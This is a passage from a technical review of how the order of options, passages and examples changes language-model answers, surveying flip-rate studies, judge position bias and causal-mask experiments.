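It is also unclear whether longer reasoning causes position bias or the bias causes longer reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question, and tend to reason excessively when later steps conflict with it. If an option's position influences that guess, bias could lengthen the reasoning. *More Thinking, More Bias* also includes experiments that cut the reasoning short, which NeuronFeed describes as evidence that length is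 a cause of bias. Both effects could be present.

Reasoning does not seem to reliably reduce bias in general. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tests seven models from four families for a range of cognitive biases, not position bias in particular. The experiment limited the reasoning models to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens, over 12,350 calls in total. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its ordinary counterpart, and no model's bias reliably declined as the amount of reasoning grew.

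### Choices that the content does not settle

Many decisions that people hand to models have no correct answer, and position influences these more than it influences MMLU questions, which each have one correct option that a model can find by reasoning. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and risk. They presented each pair twice, swapping the labels the second time, and counted how often a model chose the same slot both times.

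In seven open models that answered directly, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It decided 14% of choices when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. This fits what the loss function would lead us to expect, that position matters most when the content leaves the prediction uncertain. The same pattern may also explain why Li and colleagues found wider gaps in languages the models know less well.

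Increasing model size did not reliably reduce position effects. Position decided 38% of near-equal choices in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 59% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In Qwen3, the share fell from 53% at 8 billion parameters to 39% at 14 billion. When the two portfolios were identical, the smaller Llama gave its favored label an average probability of about 58%, and the larger one gave it about 87%. GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose the favored label more than 99% of the time. Neither choice is worse when the portfolios are identical, but these results show that capable models can have strong position preferences that a test with clear answers would not reveal.

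Buchanan and Foster then asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to explain their reasoning before choosing. They describe the model's log-odds for option A over option B as

$$\Delta u = \alpha + \kappa\,(\Delta\mu - \beta\,\Delta R),$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in expected return in percentage points and $\Delta R$ is the difference in a measure of risk. The constant $\alpha$ is the advantage that A gets from its position alone. The other two constants are the strength of the model's preferences, $\kappa$, and its aversion to risk, $\beta$. Dividing $\alpha$ by $\kappa$ converts the position effect into the extra return that would offset it, with the risk term held fixed.

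| Model | $\alpha$, direct | Equivalent return | $\alpha$, with reasoning | Equivalent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 4.5 points | 2.63 | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 3.9 points | 1.52 | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.9 points | 2.13 | 8.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | 1.0 points | −1.14 | −1.9 points |

The position effect grew in all four models, and in Qwen3 it switched from favoring A to favoring B. Part of the growth in $\alpha$ reflects more decisive choices overall, because $\kappa$ also rose. But the equivalent return grew too, so position came to matter more relative to the content of the options.

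The Qwen3 result is not reliable evidence about reasoning. Without reasoning, its $\alpha$ was 0.30 on the main set of portfolio pairs but averaged −0.99 on randomly drawn pairs, so changing the pairs can reverse the sign. The other three models gave similar values on both sets. Log-odds measured after reasoning are also hard to interpret, because once a model has written that A is the better choice, the final letter is almost certain. A modest tilt toward one position in the reasoning can therefore appear as a large $\alpha$. Buchanan and Foster report how often position decided the choice for direct answers but not for answers given after reasoning, so the practical size of the increase is unclear.

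The contrast with MMLU is still plausible. Reasoning about an exam question can turn up facts that rule out three of the options, but it cannot establish which of two portfolios with different risks is correct, so a model may instead justify the option that position already favored. Buchanan and Foster suggest this explanation but did not test it. The tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of options and the range of model sizes tested.

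Models acting as judges show a similar divide. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that position affected reasoning models much less on factual questions than on pairs of answers that people had ranked by preference. The reasoning models tended to favor the last option, but so did DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialized reasoning model, so the tendency may not come from reasoning.

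When a model writes a multiple-choice question, it can put the right answer under any letter. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that every model tested placed right answers unevenly, and some of the larger ones, including the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were strongly biased. Reasoning versions were somewhat less biased than ordinary ones, but still substantially so.

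### Prompt templates and the internal effects of size

Larger models are also less sensitive to changes in wording and format that don't affect the order. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models and made small changes to the template around a question, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". They examined how combinations of words in the question contributed to the final answer.

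They call the contribution of a combination an interaction. To calculate it, they hide different subsets of the words and record the log-odds $v$ that the model gives to the correct answer. For the two words in "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the interaction is

$$I = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

This is the effect of having both words together, beyond what each contributes alone. The same alternating sum extends to larger combinations, and all the interactions add up exactly to the model's output.

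When a template change altered the answer, about half of the important interactions among words changed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and roughly the same strength. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Larger models were less sensitive overall, but the improvement came mainly from interactions among a few words, which were already the most stable. Interactions among many words remained unstable.

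This suggests that a model's answer can stay stable while its internal computation does not, though it does not show that such answers are about to fail. Large changes in separate interactions can cancel out, and because the measure uses proportional changes, a doubling counts the same whether the interaction was weak or strong. Template sensitivity also differs from order sensitivity. Qin and colleagues found that solved examples in the prompt reduced template sensitivity, whereas in tests by Li and colleagues, examples widened the position gap in three of the eight models when they answered directly.

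### Differences other than size

Models in the same family can differ in architecture as well as parameter count. Qin and colleagues found that dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were generally less sensitive to templates than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. Dense models may also be less sensitive to position. The mixture-of-experts Qwen3 with 30 billion total parameters has an average English gap of 8.2 points, compared with 3.8 points for the dense Qwen3 with 32 billion. This 4.4-point difference is larger than the difference between the average gaps of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.

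Training can matter as much as model size. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training existing ones, such as Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, these two were more than twice as sensitive to the order of examples as the Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The difference was 2.28 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.68 at 7 billion, while sensitivity fell by 1.04 points from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest. The distilled models are reasoning models, so the result is also evidence that such models are not generally immune to order effects.

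Distillation also complicates comparisons within Qwen3, because Alibaba trained the smaller models partly on the output of larger ones. A small model may be less sensitive to order partly because of this training, which would make the effect of size look weaker than it is.

The four Qwen2.5 models probably give the cleanest comparison by size, because all are dense and none is a distilled reasoning model. Their sensitivity to example order fell by 0.89 points between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.15 points between 1.5 and 7 billion.

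## Reordering tests on individual answers

A position gap compares averages, so it misses flips that cancel out. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that when a Llama model reasoned before answering, the spread in its accuracy across the four answer letters fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. So the smaller position gaps that often come with reasoning don't necessarily mean more stable answers.

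Older studies that shuffled the input and compared overall scores have the same limitation, because those scores don't measure how many answers changed. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *The Order Effect*. In a task that asked for the passage most relevant to a search query, shuffling the passages lowered GPT-4o's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 0.49 to 0.45 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.48 to 0.43. Adding five solved examples to the prompt did not reduce GPT-4o's drop. Counting the changed answers requires comparing the answers to each question, as the researchers did informally when they asked GPT-4o mini whether a son who builds Lego castles or a daughter who designs Lego gardens is smarter. It picked whichever child came first in the options.

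### Five kinds of reordering

Facet-Probe is the broadest audit of individual answers. In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models that take images as well as text. Six were closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 12 were open models with up to 38 billion parameters. They ran more than 400,000 trials across 12 datasets. Every model got each question in the same six orders, and the results are any-flip rates.

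The audit reordered answer options, short passages of evidence, whole documents in a search ranking, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images. Answers to the mixed questions were often paragraphs, so another model judged whether they were equivalent, which makes their flip rates less exact. The table gives flip rates in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Options | Passages | Documents | Images | Text and images | Mean |
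|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 2B | 67 | 57 | 41 | 58 | 71 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 4B | 46 | 47 | 23 | 33 | 53 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 9B | 40 | 41 | 28 | 20 | 52 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
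| All 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

Every model changed some answers when its input was reordered. Gemini-Pro 3.1 did best, with the 13.4% average mentioned earlier. Within the Qwen family, size helped most when answer options were reordered, where the flip rate fell by about two-thirds. But when documents were reordered, the 27-billion-parameter model changed its answers more often than the 4-billion one.

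Paruchuri and colleagues estimated capability from the same answers in which they counted flips, so instability can directly lower a model's capability score and contribute to the correlation of about −0.95 between capability and flip rate. Models from one family also aren't independent data points. But *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports the same pattern in text-only tests of 41 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Across 12 benchmarks, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was also −0.95, and the association held when accuracy was measured on questions not used to count flips. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities.

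A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer will change under reordering. Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models how confident they were in their answers to medical questions. A user might expect an answer given with 90% confidence to change at most 10% of the time. Answers changed more often than the models' stated confidence implied, by 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

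### How much of this is noise

Paruchuri and colleagues subtracted the noise floor, which they measured by repeating one order six times, from the flip rate:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = F_{\text{six orders}} - F_{\text{same order}}.$$

The control covers only the two Gemini models. Besides the medical images described earlier, it included medical questions accompanied by passages. Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 11% of these questions when the passage order stayed fixed and on 20% when it varied. Gemini-Flash 3 did so on 15% and 21%, respectively. When the researchers reordered the answer options in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they attributed about 51% to 75% of the answer changes to order.

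So a large part of the measured flip rate can be noise, and the 13.4% headline figure is not corrected for it. One set of repeat runs gave overall noise floors of 12.7% for Gemini-Pro and 18.7% for Gemini-Flash, about the same as their average flip rates. Those runs apparently cover a different mix of tests, so subtracting the floors from the flip rates would be misleading. In another check, the researchers asked each question three times in every order and took the majority answer. Flip rates for the six closed models changed by no more than four percentage points, which suggests noise does not explain most flips.

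Higher temperatures make token selection more random, which makes the effect of order harder to see. With reordered options, the contribution of order fell from about 5 points at temperature zero to about 2 points at higher temperatures for both Gemini models. The Claude and ChatGPT reasoning models did not accept a temperature setting, so their flip rates include an unknown amount of sampling noise.

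*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) partly fills that gap. It had models sort items into ordered categories and measured how often the chosen category changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 95% interval for that rate was 7% to 16% when the labels moved and 0% to 2% for noise. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the corresponding intervals were 10% to 20% and 2% to 8%. Order sensitivity above the noise floor is therefore not limited to Facet-Probe or to Google's models.

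### How large a model would have to be

The mean flip rates of the five Qwen models allow a rough extrapolation. A straight line through the logarithms of size and flip rate gives

$$F(N) \approx 0.60\,N^{-0.216},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. On this curve, doubling the parameters cuts the flip rate by about 14%, and halving the flip rate takes about 25 times as many parameters. A flip rate of 1% would need

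$$N \approx \left(\frac{0.60}{0.01}\right)^{1/0.216} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{8}\ \text{billion parameters}.$$

That is about six million times the size of the 27-billion-parameter model, and about 100,000 times the size of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.

This extrapolation is only illustrative, because five points cannot establish that the curve is a power law or that it continues over another six orders of magnitude. If the fit uses only the three largest models, the exponent falls to about 0.13 and the required increase grows from six million times to roughly 150 billion times. The 27-billion-parameter model also ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits, whereas the smaller ones used 16, which may have raised its flip rate and flattened the curve. Another model family, InternVL3.5, would give a different estimate, since its flip rate fell only from 42% at 4 billion parameters to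 39% at 38 billion.

Noise is also a problem because the rates in the fit include it. Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed 3% of its answers on medical images without any reordering, so its measured flip rate there could not have been 1% even if order had no effect. The extrapolation still shows that if flip rates keep falling as slowly as they did in this family, greater size alone will not bring them near zero at any size a developer could build.

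### Prompts, extra reasoning and voting

Paruchuri and colleagues also tried to reduce flips without retraining, mostly with the two Gemini models. Their most successful prompt, described earlier, had the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form and cut Gemini-Pro's flip rate on medical questions by 12 points. With the same prompt, the two models' flip rates on visual mathematics problems stayed at 29% and 35%. The prompt also made almost no difference on easier text questions, where Gemini-Pro already flipped on 10% or less.

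The one clear gain, Gemini-Pro's 12-point improvement, is uncertain because it is only slightly larger than the difference between two baseline measurements. Gemini-Pro's flip rate on the same medical dataset was 20% in the noise-floor test but 30% here before any change to the prompt, and these tests used 50 or 100 questions each. Adding a step in which the model reconciled several passes brought Gemini-Pro's flip rate back up to 29% and raised Gemini-Flash's from 30% to 40%. Adding a short note about order to the prompt raised flip rates by two points on average across five models.

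Longer reasoning reduced flips where they were common. Raising Gemini-Pro's limit from about 1,000 reasoning tokens to 24,000 lowered its flip rate on the medical questions from 41% to 28%. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 11% at both limits.

Asking the question in several orders was more useful for detecting unstable answers than for correcting them. Comparing the answers from two orders caught 47% to 80% of the text questions whose answers flipped across six orders, and it never flagged a stable one. Averaged over 26 combinations of model and dataset, a single answer was right 62.9% of the time. A majority vote over three orders raised this to 64.8%, and a vote over six gave 64.0%. Even choosing the best order with hindsight gave only 67.4%, so most wrong answers in these tests did not result from an unlucky order.

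### Why the law school test produced so few changes

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Ku, who found that shuffling the answer options did not meaningfully change reasoning models' scores on the Law School Admission Test. On a set of 1,037 questions, the best models' answers also almost never switched between right and wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Questions that switched between right and wrong |
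|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1T | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% |
| QwQ, 32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% |

These results look very different from Facet-Probe's, but much of the difference is arithmetic. A question has one right answer, so a model that flips on it must be wrong under at least one order. Ok and colleagues use this fact to derive a cap on the flip rate $F$. For $m$ orders and average accuracy $A$,

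$$F \le m(1 - A).$$

Ok and colleagues state this limit on flips for rotations of the options, but the same reasoning applies to any set of orders. GPT-5 averaged about 98.75% accuracy over Ku's two orders, so it could not have flipped on more than 2.5% of the questions, however sensitive it might be to order on harder questions. At the 62.9% accuracy typical of Facet-Probe's text and image tests, the same calculation sets no limit for six orders.

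The flip rate also depends on how many orders are tested. If one order in six changes the answer to a question, Facet-Probe counts that question as a flip, but only a third of the pairs of orders give different answers, as in the earlier example. Gemini-Pro's 11% flip rate for answer options could therefore be as low as 3.7% in a two-order test.

Ku's last column also leaves out changes from one wrong option to another, so it can understate the flip rate. The omission hardly matters for GPT-5, which was wrong under both orders on about 1% of the questions. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model was wrong under both on about 28%, so its true flip rate is between 30% and 58%. Counting every changed answer would widen the difference between large and small models.

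Noise could account for many of these changes. Ku also ran each question five times in the same order. The six stronger models gave five identical answers to 89% to 95% of the questions, but the distilled 7-billion-parameter model did so for only 35%. When five answers are not all the same, two picked at random differ at least 40% of the time. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model in the same order would therefore disagree on at least 26% of the questions, not much less than the 30% that switched after shuffling. In the small models, about as many questions switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and Ku infers from this that the changes are random. The repeated runs are better evidence, since opposite position biases could also produce that balance.

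Other easy tasks give similarly low rates. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 flipped on one of 106 sentiment questions, two of 82 questions about classes of hardware and none of 58 about support tickets. Its accuracy was at least 96.6% on all three. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a study in which Tamba tested four commercial models on every order of the options and could detect position bias only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

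The same contrast appears within Facet-Probe. When a request clearly pointed to one software tool, reordering the tool descriptions never changed either Gemini model's choice in 200 cases. On a harder set, reordering changed the two models' choices in 52% and 55% of cases. Reordering solved examples changed at most 0.5% of their answers to school mathematics problems but 32% to 54% of those to programming problems, which often have several acceptable solutions.

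The two studies are therefore compatible. Capable models are nearly stable on questions that are easy for them, and more questions are easy for a more capable model. Greater capability can move order sensitivity to harder questions without removing it, and a test on which models score 98% cannot detect that shift.

### Models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and one answer has to come first. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 such judges. They presented every pair in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the first answer half the time. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons the first answer won, which means a judge that always chose the first answer would score 0.5. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels,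 scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B.

They also measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdict, both on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
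| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

A judge with low bias can still give unstable verdicts. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same bias, but Kimi flips more than twice as often on MT-Bench. Repeatable verdicts can also be unfair. Qwen3 8B was the most consistent judge when given the same pair in the same order again, so its flips are mostly an effect of position.

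The flip rates are probably more reliable than the bias scores. If a judge has to pick a winner, its flip rate must be at least twice its bias, but Qwen3 8B's flip rate on MT-Bench is about equal to its bias. MT-Bench allows ties, which may have lowered the first answer's share below 0.5 even if the judge had no preference for either position.

Size is hard to isolate here as well. GPT-5.4 has a higher bias than GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a bias of 0.002, compared with 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off for Flash and could only limit it to 128 tokens for Pro. They also suppressed reasoning in most of the other reasoning models, so the results provide little evidence about judges that reason at length.

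In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models a much harder judging task, with reasoning on. They paired experiment designs from published machine-learning papers with versions containing one deliberate flaw. The median change affected only 2% of the text. Models saw 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to pick the sounder design. A model that was right in only one order chose the same position both times. Because there were only two options, the share of such pairs counts every flip and is therefore the two-order flip rate.

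Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on 47% of the pairs, although it was one of the most stable judges in the other study. Its accuracy averaged 66% across the two orders, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each flipped on 14%. The comparison most relevant to size is between two Qwen3 reasoning models, which flipped on 28.1% of the pairs with 30 billion parameters and 28.5% with 235 billion.

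The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, did better but still changed their choice when the order changed on very roughly a sixth to a fifth of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 declined to judge about 8% of the pairs and chose correctly in both orders on 79.6% of the rest. None of these reordering studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

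The rates would be lower on a typical set of research proposals. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had already solved in both orders. Human reviewers' verdicts suggest that about 14% of the remaining pairs have no clear flaw. They also ran each order only once, so the study doesn't measure how often a model's answer changes when the order stays the same.

Models that changed their choice when the designs were reordered had usually recognized the flaw in one of the orders. Another model checked the reasoning behind 8,781 choices that were correct in only one order and found that 85.5% of them identified the planted flaw and explained it correctly. In the other order, the same model had preferred the flawed design. One model called excluding certain failures from a calculation a red flag, then praised the same exclusion after the designs changed places. Most models were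 right more often when the sound design came first.

More reasoning improved accuracy in every model whose effort the researchers could adjust, with diminishing returns. But Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their best. The researchers also had models score each design separately, which left no pair to reorder. Accuracy was 4 to 19 points lower than the average for paired judgments, because the models could no longer compare the designs directly.

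Scoring answers separately can also introduce another order, because the instructions may list the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favored certain positions in a list of five possible scores, and that these positions varied by judge. In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ten judgments with the list in varied, balanced orders agreed with human ratings better than ten with the list in its usual order. The results for the other four combinations were inconclusive.

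## Why order matters inside the network

Causal attention prevents each token from attending to later ones, so rearranging a prompt changes what the network can compute about each part of it. In small open models, moving a passage from before a multiple-choice question to after its options lowers accuracy about as much as deleting the passage.

### Attention and the causal mask

A language model is a stack of layers. Every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that at first encodes only the token itself and picks up information from other tokens as it passes through the layers. Attention is the step that transfers this information. From each hidden state, a layer computes three further lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query $q_i$ of token $i$ with the key $k_j$ of each token $j$ that token $i$ may use, and turns the results into weights:

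$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad j \le i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The weights for each token add up to 1. The layer uses them to average the values $v_j$ and adds the result to the old hidden state:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j.$$

Keeping the old state in the sum is called a residual connection. Between attention steps, the network processes each token separately.

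The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. Decoder-only models, which include most current chatbots, use it throughout. Encoder-only models such as BERT let every token use every other token. Encoder-decoder models read the input without a causal mask and write the output with one (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026).

Suppose a prompt contains the passage "The shop shuts at six", the question "When does the shop shut?" and the options "A: five" and "B: six". The table shows which parts each token can use. Within its own part, a token can use only what comes before it.

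| Token in | Passage first | Passage last |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | passage | question, options, passage |
| Question | passage, question | question |
| Options | passage, question, options | question, options |
| Final position, which gives the answer | everything | everything |

If the passage comes first, the hidden state of "six" in option B can encode that it matches the passage. But if the passage comes last, option B has the same hidden states whether the shop shuts at five or at six, no matter how many layers or parameters the model has.

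### Moving the passage to the end

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured the effect in 21 decoder-only Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four reading tests with four options per question and took each model's most probable letter as its answer. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, a loss of 14.7 points.

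The loss was 6 to 7 points on LogiQA (logic) and SciQ (science), but 21 to 25 points on the two RACE tests (English reading). Ok and Lee attribute the difference to RACE's longer passages. The loss also depends on how much the passage helps. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of the SciQ questions without a passage, so a badly placed one could not lower its score much.

Models may lose accuracy when the passage follows the options because they have rarely seen that order. If instruction training made models depend on the usual format, instruction-tuned models should lose more than base models, which have had only pretraining. Across nine matched pairs, the losses were about the same, 14.1 and 14.7 points. Showing the models five solved examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These tests do not fully rule out the explanation, because base models may have learned the usual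 format in pretraining, and five examples may be too few to change that.

Models forgetting the options while reading the passage cannot explain the loss in accuracy. When Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat the options, the models did so correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

The remaining possible cause was the causal mask. Decoder-only models lost 14.72 points, encoder-decoder models 2.30, and encoder-only models 0.02. The encoder-only result is uninformative because those models scored between 20% and 24%, no better than guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. The encoder-decoder models, four versions of Flan-T5, averaged 49% to 77%, so their small loss is some evidence that the mask matters, though they also differ from the others in training.

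A better comparison is Dream 7B, which generates text by filling in blanks and lets each token use later ones. Its base version scored 77.6% with the passage first and 78.0% with it last. The base Qwen2.5 model of about the same size scored 82% with the passage first and lost 16.4 points with it last. FalconMamba 7B has no attention but processes text strictly from left to right, and its two versions lost 18.2 and 18.7 points. The cause is therefore probably left-to-right processing in general, of which the causal mask is the most common form.

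### Changing what the options can use

Ok and Lee also intervened in the 21 models directly.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from using it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, option states copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8% |

Blocking the options from using the passage lowered accuracy far below the passage-last level, so it must have done more than hide the passage from the options. The extra loss comes from the Qwen models, which lost 40 points on average. Several fell to the level of guessing even on SciQ, where they had scored about 90% with the passage last. They may have malfunctioned under a mask they had not been trained with. The Llama and Gemma models lost 12 points on average, close to the 14 they lost when the passage moved to the end,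 so for these two families the block reproduces the effect of putting the passage last well.

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another. Ok and Lee ran each question with the passage first and with the passage last, then replaced the option states in the middle and later layers of the passage-last run with those from the passage-first run. This raised accuracy by about 9 points in the Qwen models and 7 in the Gemma models, but lowered it by 1 point in the Llama models. The Llama result is the main evidence against a single mechanism for all families, although patching can also fail because the copied states come from a different position in the prompt.

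Repeating the options after the passage helped all 21 models, by 4 to 14 points, and closed more than half of the average gap. The causal-mask explanation predicts this gain, because tokens in the repeated options can attend to the passage.

### How a bad order produces an ungrounded answer

The open models were about as accurate with the passage last as with no passage. FalconMamba's base version did slightly worse with the passage last (54.0%) than without it (56.8%). In this case, order sensitivity and grounding failure are the same problem, because the prompt contains the evidence but the model chooses an option mostly from its stored knowledge and from how plausible the option sounds.

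Moving the passage to the end also makes the order of the options matter more. It lowered scores by 22.4 points when the right answer was option A, but by 9.9 points when it was option D, which comes just before the passage.

Models can still use a passage that comes after the question. Ok and Lee gave ten instruction-tuned and base models SQuAD 2.0 questions without answer options, and scored the overlap between their answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100. The average was 17.3 with no passage, 49.5 with the passage after the question and 61.2 with it before, so the worse order still provided almost three-quarters of the benefit. Order mattered more when they added four irrelevant passages that resembled the question. The score was then 39.9 with the passages before the question and 24.7 with them after, so the worse order provided only about a third of the benefit.

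The difference probably arises because a model can copy an answer straight from a passage, but for a multiple-choice question it must also match the answer to an option. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) also links position to grounding, without changing the layout. It found that models used the later parts of a supplied text less, even when the text had only 50 sentences. Shuffling the sentences changed this pattern by only about 5%, so the cause was mostly the sentences' position rather than their content.

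### Whether larger models compensate

The causal mask is the same at every model size. When the passage comes last, the mask hides it only from the options. The passage tokens can still use the options, and the final position can use everything. Ok and Lee argue that all the matching must then happen at the final position, but the network could also match options to the passage while processing the passage. They acknowledge that a capable enough network could compensate for options encoded without the passage, so larger models might learn to do so.

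Up to 9 billion parameters, the results show no such trend. The table gives the loss in accuracy points from placing the passage last.

| Models | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.5B: 10.7; 1.5B: 16.1; 3B: 17.7; 7B: 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.5B: 11.9; 1.5B: 18.6; 3B: 16.8; 7B: 14.7 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 15.1; 1.7B: 17.1; 4B: 18.1 |
| Llama 3, base | 1B: 10.0; 3B: 15.0; 8B: 16.7 |
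| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 1B: 10.8; 3B: 13.7; 8B: 12.1 |
| Gemma 2, base | 2B: 13.4; 9B: 16.3 |
| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | 2B: 15.2; 9B: 12.7 |

In six of the seven rows, the largest model loses more than the smallest. The smallest models make poor use of a passage in any position, so they have less to lose. Instruction-tuned models seem to improve again at the largest sizes, but each row has only two or three data points, which are too few to establish a decline in the loss.

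Larger models are still more accurate in both orders. With the passage last, the base Qwen2.5 model scores 45% at 0.5 billion parameters and 65% at 7 billion. But the 1.5-billion-parameter version scores 74% with the passage first, so on these tests putting the passage first improves accuracy more than a nearly fivefold increase in size.

There is little evidence from larger models. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next lost 20.1 points on LogiQA, the only test reported for it, compared with about 13 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Gemini 3 Flash, whose size Google does not disclose, scored 87.4% with the passage first, 75.5% with it last and 66.4% without it. Unlike the small models, it therefore benefited somewhat from a passage at the end, but it still scored 11.8 points lower than with the passage first.

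When Gemini reasoned step by step, the loss shrank to 2.0 points and accuracy rose in both orders. The reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt, so the model can use them to compare the options with the passage. In the 21 open models, reasoning halved the loss to 7.5 points, but this is weaker evidence because their measured accuracy fell in both orders, by 11 points with the passage first and 4 with it last, and Ok and Lee scored these answers differently.

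Repeating the entire prompt has a similar effect, because every token in the second copy can use the whole first copy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as expected given the mask. With step-by-step reasoning, there were 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. According to *PARTREP* (2026), repetition doubles the memory needed for the prompt and quadruples the attention computation, but repeating only the least predictable tokens keeps most of the gain with less overhead.

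Developers still give advice about prompt order for much stronger models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting long documents above the question and reports that this helps all of Anthropic's models. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also recommends putting questions after large amounts of data. Neither guide gives figures for the effect, so the advice shows that these developers still think order matters, but not how much it affects results.

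### Position encodings and the pull toward both ends

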